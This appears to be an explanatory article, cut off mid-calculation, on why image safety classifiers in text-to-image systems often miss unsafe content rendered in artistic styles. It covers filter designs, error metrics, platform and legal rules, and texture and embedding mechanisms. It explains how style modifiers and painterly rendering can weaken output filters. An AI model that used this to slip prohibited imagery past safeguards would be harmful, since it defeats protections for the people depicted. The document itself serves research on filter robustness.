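# Artistic Style and Image Safety Filters in Text-to-Image Systems

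## How image safety filters decide, and where style enters

Text-to-image systems generate pictures from written descriptions. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E brought them to a wide public in 2022, and people soon requested sexual, violent and hateful pictures. Developers commonly respond with an output filter, which checks a generated image before the user sees it. The filter uses an image safety classifier, a model that labels an image safe or unsafe, often with a category and a score.

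Researchers have reported that output filters may allow content in a painting that they would block in a photograph. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images and found that the classifiers often missed unsafe content in artistic renderings. They treated it as an open question whether such content is still unsafe when it appears as art, which is a question about rules. Why style affects a classifier's output depends on what the classifier computes.

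### One request, from text to picture

A harmless request such as "a harbour at dawn" goes first to a prompt filter, if the system has one, which checks the wording before any image is generated. The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words, while a more elaborate one scores the whole sentence with a language model. This request contains nothing objectionable, so it passes to the image model, which generates the picture.

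Now suppose the user adds "in watercolour". This is a style modifier, a phrase that sets how the picture looks (its medium, genre or period) rather than what it shows. A list of forbidden words has no reason to include "watercolour", since banning art terms would turn away illustrators and prevent very little harm. If the request names a forbidden subject, the list will catch that name with or without the modifier. A filter that scores whole sentences might give a higher or lower score because of the added words, but they are harmless and usually don't trigger it. Their effect appears at the next step, in the image itself, which has washes of colour and soft edges instead of photographic texture.

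The finished image then goes to the output filter. Boykis (2022) described this stage in Stable Diffusion after the filter had blocked a picture of dolphins. Before showing the image, the software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image or text so that similar items have similar numbers. It then compares the embedding with stored ones and shows the user a black image if any match is too close.

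The filter in this design classifies the image without receiving the prompt. It can't use the word "watercolour", but the brushwork in the image may affect its decision. How much style disturbs the result depends on what the classifier extracts from the pixels.

### From skin pixels to trained networks

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) describes how early nudity filters classified pixels as skin or not-skin by colour, then used the proportion of skin pixels in the image as a measure of explicitness. If 30,000 of an image's 100,000 pixels are classified as skin, the ratio is 0.3, and a filter with a limit of 0.25 blocks the image. Lighting and differences in skin colour made the count less accurate, and people in bikinis, especially larger people, could trigger the filter. Style also affects the count, because a painter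 may give a body any colour. Even in photographs, the ratio was a poor measure of nudity, since a close portrait of a face can contain more skin than a distant nude.

Convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from labelled examples, replaced filters that counted skin-coloured pixels. Researchers widely use NudeNet, an open-source package built on such networks. Its documentation, *An ensemble of Neural Nets for Nudity Detection and Censoring*, lists a classifier that labels a whole image safe or unsafe and a detector that locates faces and covered or exposed body parts.

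Published accounts of NudeNet's training data conflict. Qu and colleagues describe the classifier as an Xception network trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images. Riccio and colleagues give the same number but a different network, ResNet50. The developer, notAI-tech, gives 160,000 as the figure for the detector, and says the detector's images came from the classifier's dataset. That dataset seems to be much larger, since the Canadian Centre for Child Protection puts the NudeNet collection at more than 700,000 images, taken from social media, image hosts and adult sites. Both papers therefore probably used the detector's figure for the classifier. The Centre also found child sexual abuse images in the collection, which is reason enough not to retrain on it as it stands.

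The NudeNet dataset, as Qu and colleagues describe it, includes classes for drawings and for hentai (Japanese-style sexually explicit drawings), so NudeNet's training data was not limited to photographs. Their paper lists the classifier as trained on "real-world" images, but uses the term to mean images not generated by AI, which includes scanned paintings. Outsiders cannot check whether other networks of this type were also trained on drawings. Yahoo's model, which circulates as OpenNSFW2, and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, were both trained on their companies' private collections.

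### Classifiers built on CLIP

Many later classifiers start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a private collection of 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP places images and texts in one embedding space, so that a picture of a dog lies near the words "a dog". The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For an image x and a text z, with E(x) and E(z) as their embeddings,

sim(x, z) = E(x) · E(z) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(z)‖),

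which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The attraction for a developer is that CLIP has already done the hard part, and a safety classifier needs only a small decision rule on top.

Stable Diffusion's built-in filter compares each image with a fixed list of concepts, stored as text embeddings. It blocks an image x if its similarity to any concept, sim(x, cᵢ), exceeds that concept's limit, tᵢ. The code in Bumblebee's *safety checker*, a third-party version of the filter, has 17 "unsafe" and 3 "sensitive" concepts, each with a hand-set limit. According to natolambert in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to Stable Diffusion's documentation, the developers hid the list to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

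Nobody seems to have documented any training on labelled images for this filter. It relies on CLIP to recognise content, and whoever chose its concepts and limits decided what it blocks. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, where one would expect to find such training described, names CLIP as the parent model but gives only "More information needed" as the description. Qu and colleagues give only sexual concepts as examples, and they tested the filter only on sexual content. If a painting of a bloody battle passes this filter, that may not be evidence that style matters, because a photograph of the same scene may well pass too.

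The detector from LAION, a non-profit that assembles open image datasets, uses a small trained network instead of the fixed list. *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022) explains that the network takes a CLIP embedding and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "not safe for work". LAION built it to tag pictures collected from the web, and NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation still describes it as a tool for cleaning datasets.

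Its training data get a fuller account than most, in Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues' *LAION-5B* (2022). The developers collected over 682,000 images in five classes, largely by searching an earlier dataset for pictures whose embeddings lay near chosen keywords:

| Class | Images | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 369,507 | safe |
| Drawing | 39,026 | safe |
| Porn | 207,969 | unsafe |
| Sexy | 37,914 | unsafe |
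| Hentai | 28,134 | unsafe |

Drawn images make up about a tenth of the safe images and about a tenth of the unsafe ones, but the two groups differ in style. The developers added safe pictures to the "drawing" class from WikiArt, an online collection of paintings, and Danbooru, an archive of anime-style art. The unsafe pictures they added to the "hentai" class came only from Danbooru. A network trained on this collection therefore gets thousands of examples of unsafe art, mostly in anime style, while the additions from WikiArt are all labeled "safe". Some labels may also be wrong, since Schuhmann notes that people had not checked all the training data by hand.

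Q16 is meant to detect a wider range of content. It is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) began with two ordinary sentences, one describing an image as positive and one as negative. They left CLIP unchanged and adjusted only the embeddings of the two sentences to separate a set of labelled images as well as possible. A new image gets the label of the closer embedding.

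The labelled images came from a psychological database described in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018), which contains 2,941 photographs with moral ratings from 2,716 people. Q16's developers took the 962 images with a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 above 3.5 as counterexamples. The best version classified about 96% of them correctly in cross-validation, where each image is classified by a model that was not trained on it. That is impressive for so few examples, but the training and test images were all photographs, so the result is almost no evidence of how well Q16 classifies paintings.

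The MultiHeaded classifier, a much smaller effort also built on CLIP, was instead trained on 800 images made by text-to-image models. It has separate outputs for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Of the five conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench*, it is the only one listed with generated training images.

### Judges that take written instructions

The classifiers described so far use a definition of "unsafe" fixed in advance, by labels or by a list of concepts. A vision-language judge takes an image and a written policy and answers in words whether the image breaks the policy. Qu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP, all several generations old by 2026. They gave each model three instructions. The first was to say whether the image was safe or unsafe, the second added definitions of the forbidden content, and the third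 also told the model to set aside its own definition. A small language model then sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. Refusals counted as unsafe, and the majority of the three verdicts determined the final classification.

LLaVA and GPT-4V are general-purpose models that their developers did not train as image filters. LLaVA learned from image-caption data and from instructions and answers written by another model. The paper gives no training data for GPT-4V, a closed commercial product. A written policy can mention art, unlike a list of 20 sexual concepts, but the model may not apply the policy equally to paintings and photographs. LLaVA processes images through CLIP's image encoder, so any problem the encoder has with style could carry over. The wording of the instruction also affects performance. GPT-4V's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.61 with the bare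 question to 0.71 with the most explicit version.

### Counting the errors

That score is an F1, and the dispute about style depends on which errors one counts. Most classifiers return a number and label an image unsafe if that number is above a threshold. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, is an unsafe image that the classifier labels safe. A false positive is a safe image that it labels unsafe, such as the dolphins.

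Suppose a filter checks 1,000 images, of which 100 are unsafe. The counts are invented.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, passed | Safe, blocked | Safe, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 56 | 4 | 20 | 520 |
| Paintings | 24 | 16 | 20 | 340 |
| All | 80 | 20 | 40 | 860 |

Recall is the share of unsafe images that the filter blocks, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked images that are unsafe, here 80 of 120, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of safe images that the filter blocks, here 40 of 900, or about 4%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73. Accuracy, the share of all images judged correctly, is 94%, but a filter that blocked nothing would still score 90% on these images. The 94.7% accuracy that NudeNet's developers claim, as reported by Riccio and colleagues, is therefore hard to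 interpret without knowing the proportion of unsafe images in the test set.

If the threshold is raised so that the filter blocks 60 unsafe images and only 10 safe ones, precision rises to 86% and recall falls to 60%. F1 barely changes, from 0.73 to 0.71, even though twice as many unsafe images get through. You can't tell from F1 alone whether a filter is strict or lax, and real classifiers do differ in strictness. On hateful images, Qu and colleagues found that Q16 missed 31% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, whereas GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Q16 had the better F1, but a company that cares mostly about misses might prefer GPT-4V.

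Developers also settle this trade-off through choices less visible than the threshold. For their work on whole datasets, Q16's developers lowered the cut-off rating for a "negative" training image from 2.5 to 1.5, which changes what the classifier learns to detect. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues' *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) used two classifiers, one of them NudeNet, and counted an image as inappropriate if either flagged it. This rule can only raise recall, but it combines the false positives of both classifiers. The researchers left out Stable Diffusion's own filter because its false positive rate was too high for their purposes, though they thought it suitable for warning users.

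Precision also depends on how common unsafe images are. According to *LAION-5B*, an early version of LAION's detector, built on a different network from the CLIP one, caught 96.45% of unsafe test images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones. The test set held 3,000 unsafe images and 2,000 safe ones, so about 95% of the flagged images were unsafe. If only 3 images in 100 were unsafe, the same two rates would lower that share to about 27%. Recall does not shift with the mix in this way, so it is the better measure for comparing photographs with paintings.

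In the invented table, the filter catches 56 of 60 unsafe photographs (93%) but only 24 of 40 unsafe paintings (60%). The difference of 33 percentage points is the style gap, defined as recall on unsafe photographs minus recall on the same content in an artistic style. The content must match for the gap to measure the effect of style. If the 40 paintings happened to show milder scenes than the 60 photographs, or scenes from a category that the filter does not cover, the table would look the same, but style would explain none of the difference.

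## When a stylised image still breaks the rules

Measuring the style gap by comparing photographs with paintings of the same content assumes that the paintings are also unsafe, which isn't always true. If a platform permits painted nudes, a filter that passes one is working correctly, so a tester would be wrong to count that as a miss. How much style matters to a rule depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

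### Three scenes, each in three renderings

A picture that plainly approves of a street hung with swastika banners promotes Nazi ideology whether it is a photograph, an oil painting or a cartoon, because the offence lies in the symbol and the approval. The picture's purpose might excuse it. In 2025 OpenAI relaxed its image rules so that ChatGPT could draw hate symbols in educational or cultural settings, provided the picture did not glorify the ideology behind them. This exception depends on the setting and applies regardless of artistic style.

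Much the same is true of a sexualised picture of an identifiable person who never agreed to it. An oil painting in which the person is recognisable can humiliate them about as much as a photograph can. A crude cartoon may humiliate them less, and most of the harm to them is gone if nobody can tell who it shows, but the same can be true of a blurred photograph.

Another example is an adult model, invented by the image generator, posing nude in a studio. Many platforms would remove the photograph. The oil painting could pass for a museum piece, and many people who object to the photograph would not object to it. The cartoon might look like an anatomy lesson or like pornography. Style affects how explicit the picture seems and what purpose viewers think it has, but the model is nude in all three versions. Similarly, most viewers will probably find a severed arm easier to bear in a painted battle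 than in a photograph.

A final example is an image of a railway station under water in a flood that never happened. The scene itself is not objectionable, but a photorealistic version on a news feed could frighten people and disrupt travel. Few people would take an oil painting or a cartoon of it as evidence of a flood, so nearly all of the harm comes from the realism. Even the photorealistic version is harmless as a still from a disaster film, so a classifier that receives only the image can't reliably detect deception.

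### What Meta exempts

An artistic exemption permits in art what is forbidden in a photograph. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes a detailed example in *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, which allows "real world art" that depicts nudity, such as photographs of paintings and sculptures. If nudity is the focus of the artwork, Meta normally shows it only to adults and adds a warning label. But it removes digital and AI-generated nudity, whether photorealistic or not, with some exceptions, such as medical images.

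Meta's exemption therefore depends on how the picture was made, not just on how it looks. A photograph of a painted nude may stay up, while a generated nude in the same style has to come down. A classifier that uses only pixels may be unable to tell them apart. An image generator's output filter would have an easier task under such a rule. Every image it checks is generated, so the exemption would never apply, and any prohibited nude that the filter passed would be a miss, however painterly.

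Real art is not always exempt either. Meta bans some fetish imagery in artworks as well as in photographs. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy generally bans depictions of non-consensual sexual touching, though it may allow some shared to raise awareness. Its exception for art covers only real-world art that depicts no real people and has a neutral or condemning caption. A Baroque painting of a mythological scene can qualify, but not if its caption is approving.

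Meta's rules on intimate images of real people shared without consent expressly cover digitally created and AI-generated pictures. The wording still fits photographs best, since it also requires that the image be non-commercial and come from a private setting, which is an odd requirement for a generated painting. Silicon UK's *Meta Ordered To Clean Up AI-Generated Porn By Oversight Board* reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" unclear. The Board recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a broader term for manipulated media, so that the rule would depend on consent, whatever technique produced the picture. It also wanted Meta to add AI generation to its list of signs that consent is missing, which has a vengeful context, a report from the person shown, and independent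 sources such as police records or media reports.

For violence, style matters only in some cases. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* restricts some images of fictional people to adults in any style, including images of dismemberment, exposed organs and violent death. It restricts others, such as a knife piercing the skin, only when they look photorealistic. A cartoon of a severed arm is therefore for adults only, but a cartoon of a blade in an arm may be open to everyone if the injury isn't life-threatening. For fictional animals, all the listed restrictions apply only to photorealistic images.

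The dating app Bumble draws a similar but less clear line. Bumble's *Violent or Graphic Content* bans "real or realistic-appearing" blood and injury, which seems to leave out a cartoon wound. But the same list bans imagery of a person's violent or graphic death or injury without mentioning realism, so a moderator could remove the cartoon under that entry.

Many of Meta's rules restrict an image to adults or put it behind a warning without removing it. A classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has no label for those outcomes. Anyone counting how many unsafe paintings of battles it misses must first decide whether "adults only" counts as unsafe.

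### What image generators forbid, and what they block

Meta wrote these rules for users' posts. Companies that offer image generators publish their own rules, usually with much less detail about art. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) compared the guidelines of Stability AI, OpenAI, Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe as of mid-2024. All five companies banned hate and harassment, violence, explicit sexual content and "shocking" content. All but Midjourney explicitly banned deception. Only OpenAI and Midjourney also named non-explicit nudity, so a generated nude in a classical pose would have broken their rules but perhaps not those of the other three.

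The researchers then tested five models: three from Stability AI, one from Midjourney, and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's Bing. They tried 161 prompts on each, and the systems censored about 24% of the 805 attempts. Most of the prompts asked for "hyperrealistic" pictures of people, often with a stigmatised illness or occupation, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how the systems treat art. Thirty prompts, however, concerned artistic nudity. All five models rejected every prompt that contained the word "nude" or a word derived from it, even when the prompt named a famous artwork or described museum visitors looking at a sculpture. On DALL·E 3, 83% of the prompts about artistic nudity were moderated in some way.

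The content the systems blocked did not match the companies' written guidelines. Midjourney's guidelines ruled out even non-explicit nudity, but its model was the most permissive of the five overall and produced a new version of Michelangelo's *David*. Stability AI's guidelines mentioned only explicit content, yet its systems refused the museum scene. They also generated some reworkings of famous nudes, which their output filters evidently allowed. Riccio and colleagues concluded that the prompt filters probably matched keywords regardless of context.

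This mismatch makes misses harder to count. The *David* is a miss under Midjourney's published rule, but the company may have tuned its filter to a more lenient, unpublished rule, under which the filter worked. Outsiders can hold the company only to its published rules. The audit is also limited because the researchers did not repeat prompts to see whether the outcome varied, and because newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

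OpenAI has since rewritten its rules, and its *Usage Policies* now apply to its services generally. They forbid, among other things, sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and hate-based violence. These prohibitions don't mention medium or style, so they appear to cover a painted image as much as a photographic one. A copy of the policies printed in October 2025 also restricted the use of a person's likeness without consent, "including their photorealistic image or voice". The word "including" suggests that the restriction also covers likenesses that aren't photorealistic, though OpenAI presumably singled out photorealism because it worries most about fakes that people will believe.

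OpenAI is more explicit about the role of realism in its approach to video. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that the company has stricter policies for video than for still images, citing the added realism, motion and sound. That reasoning makes more sense for the imaginary flood, which would be more convincing as a clip with sirens, than for the swastika banners.

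### Realism in European law

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and adds two prohibitions. Both take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, the other concerns child sexual abuse material, and an image's style affects the two differently.

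The prohibition on intimate images covers only "realistic" material. Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, defines realism as the depiction of a person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner". The surroundings need not be realistic, and the depiction need not fully match the person's appearance. A lifelike nude of a real politician riding a dragon would count, even if the body were invented. The recital excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, as well as artistic nudes that do not realistically depict an identifiable person.

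An oil painting could therefore fall inside or outside the ban, because the test is whether the depiction of the person looks credible, and an oil painting can be almost as lifelike as a photograph. A loose sketch would probably fall outside the ban, although other laws may still apply. The ban is narrower than the harm described earlier, since a recognisable sketch can also humiliate someone. The European Union says that limiting the ban to realistic depictions helps keep the ban's interference with freedom of expression proportionate.

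For child sexual abuse material, the new prohibition does not itself require realism. It uses the definition in Directive 2011/93/EU, so the legal status of drawn or painted material depends on that directive and on national criminal law, which in some countries also punishes non-photographic images. OpenAI bans child sexual abuse material "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and an artistic style is not a good reason for a developer to allow it.

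Both prohibitions apply to providers of systems built to produce the forbidden output, and also to providers whose systems make that output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under Recital 12, safeguards can include content classification and filtering, and should account for foreseeable misuse. A filter that caught photographs of real people but regularly missed lifelike paintings of them could therefore create legal problems for its provider, depending on the system's other safeguards.

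### Can pornography be art?

Exemptions for art depend on someone being able to tell art from pornography, and philosophers disagree about whether a work can be both. In their study of nudity filters, Riccio and colleagues report that some scholars think "pornographic art" is a contradiction in terms, while others see a grey area between the two.

Jerrold Levinson is the best-known defender of the strict view. He argues that makers of erotic art and pornographers want incompatible kinds of attention from viewers. Someone who makes erotic art wants them to notice how the picture presents its subject, including its composition and handling of the medium. A pornographer wants them to look through the picture to the body, because attention to form gets in the way of arousal. Levinson concludes that nothing can be both art and pornography, or at least that nobody can coherently intend it as both.

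Hans Maes rejects that conclusion because a maker can have more than one aim, and a viewer can find a picture arousing and also appreciate its composition, whether at once or in turn. He is also sceptical of the contrasts that usually support the strict view, such as that art is original and complex while pornography is formulaic and one-dimensional. These may describe typical cases quite well, but it doesn't follow that pornography must be formulaic, and plenty of bad art is formulaic too. Some artists deliberately blur the line between art and pornography, as Riccio and colleagues note, which seems to support Maes.

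Levinson's reply is that if the maker really wants viewers to dwell on the picture's form, "erotic art" would do and there is no need to call it pornography. Maes needs a reason to keep the harsher word for a picture that rewards this kind of attention. An obvious one is that the picture is still explicit and its maker still wants to arouse. Whether that is enough depends on how one defines pornography, so the dispute starts to look partly about words.

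If Levinson is right, an exemption for art never lets pornography through, as long as moderators identify art correctly. If Maes is right that some pictures are both art and pornography, showing that a picture is art does not settle whether a platform should display it. Maes seems to address the harder cases more honestly, but his view gives the people who write the rules more work.

Neither view makes style decisive. Riccio and colleagues quote a dictionary definition that lists painting among the media in which pornography occurs and defines pornography by the intention to arouse "erotic rather than aesthetic feelings". Visible brushwork in a hand-made painting may be some evidence that the painter cared about form, but it is much weaker evidence in a generated image, since a user can get brushwork by adding two words to a prompt.

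### Opposite labels for the same picture

Researchers who test filters need a ground truth, meaning the labels they treat as correct, even though philosophers still disagree. Two of the main studies chose opposite labels for artistic nudity.

Qu and colleagues judged the images in *UnsafeBench* by "content and intention, regardless of the representation form", using definitions from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E. Two of the researchers labelled each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable, a third labelled the images on which they disagreed, and the majority decided. A painted nude could therefore count as unsafe, and the finding that filters often miss artistic renderings depends partly on such labels.

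The labellers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The score was nearly the same for generated images (0.46) as for images from the web (0.49), so there is no sign that the generated ones were much more contentious overall. However, the researchers discarded about 29% of the generated images as not applicable, against 13% of those from the web. They say these were mainly noise, such as blurry pictures, but if some were hard to judge, the remaining images are less ambiguous than those a filter would face in use. Judging images by intention is also harder than it sounds, because a labeller usually has to guess the intention from the picture.

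Riccio and colleagues instead treated all artistic nudity as safe. Their artistic images were 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored and 3,173 pictures tagged as nudes on WikiArt. Their unsafe images were 3,043 pictures from pornographic forums on Reddit. They labelled each image by its source, so no one had to decide case by case whether a work was pornographic. They admit that any such criterion oversimplifies, and they set aside intimate images shared without consent as a separate problem.

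Their study uses "artistic" to include works that aren't stylised. Photographs and photorealistic drawings make up 67% of the censored works, so a filter could block many works that have no painterly style. A direct comparison with the results of *UnsafeBench* therefore doesn't isolate the effect of style.

Suppose a filter checks 100 photographs and 100 paintings of comparable nudes, and blocks 90 of the photographs and 30 of the paintings. The photographs are unsafe under either approach.

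| | If painted nudes are unsafe | If painted nudes are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings the filter blocks | 30 correct decisions | 30 false positives |
| Paintings the filter passes | 70 misses | 70 correct decisions |
| Recall on paintings | 30% | undefined |
| Style gap | 60 percentage points | undefined |

The filter is the same in both columns. A developer who follows Qu and colleagues would want it to block more paintings, and one who follows Riccio and colleagues would want it to block fewer. Neither choice is wrong in itself. A rule like Meta's for generated images supports the left-hand column, while a museum that wants to show its collection online would need the right-hand one.

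Nudity therefore provides poor evidence of a style gap, even though researchers have tested it heavily. Hate symbols provide better evidence, because a painted swastika that glorifies Nazism breaks the same rule as a photographed one. If a filter blocks the photograph but allows the painting, an exemption for art doesn't plausibly explain the difference.

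## Why a classifier may miss in a painting what it sees in a photograph

A filter might block a photograph of a street hung with swastika banners but pass an oil painting of the same street, even though its rule forbids both. The classifier may have learned to recognise things by photographic cues, such as the grain of cloth or the fall of light, which the painter has replaced with brushwork. Alternatively, it may detect the banners but encode them together with the painting's style in a single embedding, so that the similarity to the forbidden concept drops below the threshold. It may also have learned to treat art as safe because of how artworks were labelled in its training data.

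More than one of these explanations can apply to the same classifier, and different classifiers may fail for different reasons. But the explanations lead to different predictions, and researchers already know enough about how each classifier works to rule some of them out.

### Texture and shape

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier learned from and those it meets in use. If skin texture is enough to sort photographs of bodies into safe and unsafe, a network trained on photographs may not learn to use pose or outline as well. It would then lack the cues it needs when a painting leaves out that texture. If this explanation is right, the classifier should have trouble with paintings of any subject, and should flag safe images as well as miss unsafe ones. For example, it might mistake a peach painted in an unfamiliar style for skin.

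The best-known evidence comes from object recognition. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They selected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin, using only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which gives one picture the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with elephant skin.

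People and networks both had to assign each image to one of the 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture:

| | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

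The networks had also done much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but Geirhos and colleagues did not rely on those results. Networks tend to do badly on any kind of picture missing from their training, so a poor score on silhouettes might have had little to do with texture in particular. The conflicting images were meant to avoid this problem because they look more like natural pictures.

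In an experiment closer to the case of a painted scene, the researchers gave every picture in ImageNet the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right answer among its top five guesses for 92.9% of photographs, but for only 16.4% of the stylised pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures reached 79.0% on those and 82.6% on photographs. Its share of shape choices in the conflict test was 81%, compared with 22% for the network trained on photographs.

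A convolutional network can therefore recognise painted objects, but training on photographs alone doesn't teach it to. A test of networks that could use only 9-by-9-pixel patches of an image, with no information about how the patches fit together, suggests why. These networks reached 70.0% accuracy on photographs, where a small patch of fur is often enough to identify the animal, but only 10.0% on stylised pictures, even after training on them.

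A safety filter would probably do better on paintings than the 16.4% result suggests. The networks had to choose among 1,000 categories, while a filter usually chooses between two. The style transfer replaced nearly all of the original texture, whereas someone who paints a nude usually wants the skin to look like skin. Geirhos and colleagues also note that people found a substantial fraction of their conflict images hard to recognise.

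The conflict test forces a network to choose between two cues, so it shows which one the network favors but not whether it could have classified the image using the other alone. The patch experiment has a similar weakness, because a small patch can contain part of an outline as well as texture. The subject is still open, and *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) is about measuring and increasing convolutional networks' reliance on shape.

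The argument is weaker for classifiers built on CLIP, because CLIP's training collection is so large that it almost certainly contains many drawings and paintings. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP recognised sketched objects far better than an ImageNet-trained network that matched it on photographs. But a developer can fit a narrow decision rule on top of a broad encoder, as with Q16, and a rule that separates decent from indecent photographs may not work as well on paintings.

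Qu and colleagues favour distribution shift as the explanation for their results in *UnsafeBench*, and one of their comparisons supports it. The MultiHeaded classifier, which was trained on generated images, did better on generated images than on those from the web, while NudeNet and LAION's detector did worse. However, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which weren't trained as image filters, also did better on the generated images. Style can't explain all of a drop in performance between the two sources, because the generated images also had lower signal-to-noise ratios and higher entropy (roughly, they were noisier and more complex), and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures.

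### What NudeNet learned from

Distribution shift is a good explanation only if the classifier was trained on little art, and the sources disagree about whether NudeNet was. The answer affects a good deal of research, since the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reviewed 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet and found that 29 relied on its classifier or model.

Qu and colleagues state that they verified that NudeNet was trained only on real-world images, so they used it to test whether an artistic style confuses such classifiers. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) say instead that it was trained on both realistic photographs and illustrated images such as animations. They needed a classifier that worked on cartoons because they were using NudeNet to count explicit images from generators they had fine-tuned on cartoon and anime pictures. They infer from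 the training data that NudeNet could do this, but they cite only NudeNet itself and report no test of it.

The conflict is mostly a matter of wording, since Qu and colleagues use "real-world" to mean only "not generated by AI", and they list drawn classes in the dataset. They also sampled 1,800 images from the porn and hentai classes for a later test, so they presumably saw what those folders contained. Their class list and sampling are better evidence for Kim and colleagues' claim than anything Kim and colleagues offer.

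The developer's documentation does not state how many of the classifier's training images are drawings. The page for version 1, PyPI's *NudeNet*, lists the classes "nude" and "safe" and links to a dataset. For version 2, notAI-tech renamed the "nude" class "unsafe" and linked to the same dataset, describing it as the entire data for the classifier. Both versions were therefore probably trained on the same images. Another published description of the dataset lists only three labels (safe, sexy and nude). None is specifically for drawings, though any of the three could contain some.

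Qu and colleagues may have confused NudeNet's data with another dataset, but the evidence is weak. The five class names match those of a public dataset that alex000kim wrote scripts to assemble in *NSFW Data Scraper*. Synced (2019) reported that this dataset had over 220,000 images, far fewer than NudeNet's. But LAION's developers sorted their training images under almost the same five names, so the names seem to be common in this field.

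According to notAI-tech, the first version of NudeNet's detector was trained on 12,000 images labelled by volunteers, and only the second on the larger, automatically labelled set. The version 3 instructions in notAI-tech's *NudeNet* are for loading a newer detector. A user had asked what data the detector was trained on, and the question was still open in an early 2025 copy of the project's issue list, Ecosyste.ms' *notAI-tech/NudeNet issues and pull requests*. Kim and colleagues used both the classifier and the version 3 detector, but their statement about illustrations concerns only the classifier and is not evidence about the detector.

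Counting the drawings in the dataset would answer the question, but outsiders can't do this because the dataset contains abuse images. The developer could answer it by publishing the number of images in each class.

NudeNet's classifier probably did learn from drawn pornography. If so, it can't be missing painted nudes because its training included no art at all. It may still have seen too little art that resembles painting. Hentai mostly has clean outlines and flat colour and looks very little like oil paint, so a network could handle anime well and still fail on anything resembling a Titian. Zhelonkin and Karpov (2020), in *Training Effective Model for Real-Time Detection of NSFW Photos and Drawings*, built a convolutional network for both photographs and drawings and reached 97% on their own test set. That suggests drawings are not especially hard to learn once they are in the training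 data, but a good score on one set of drawings doesn't guarantee much about other styles.

Qu and colleagues tested NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 on oil-painting versions of unsafe photographs, and found that detection generally fell as the effect grew stronger. However, the training images for LAION's detector included about 67,000 drawn ones, NudeNet's probably included many as well, and Q16 relies on CLIP, which was trained on much more than photographs. Since none of the three was built on photographs alone, the experiment is a less direct test of distribution shift than it appears.

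### Content and style in one embedding

A CLIP embedding encodes a picture's style as well as its content, so a filter with a fixed threshold could miss a painting even if CLIP recognised everything in it.

A toy case makes the arithmetic plain. All the numbers are invented. Let the embedding of a photograph be a vector **c** of length 1, which stands for its content, and let its cosine similarity to a forbidden concept be 0.30. The filter blocks anything above 0.27, so it blocks the photograph. Now suppose that painting the same scene adds a style vector **s**, half as long as **c** and at right angles both to **c** and to the concept. The style contributes nothing to the product E(x) · E(z), so the top of the cosine formula stays the same. But the embedding is now longer, by a factor of √(1² + 0.5²) = √1.25 ≈ 1.118, and the formula divides by its length:

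0.30 / √1.25 ≈ 0.268.

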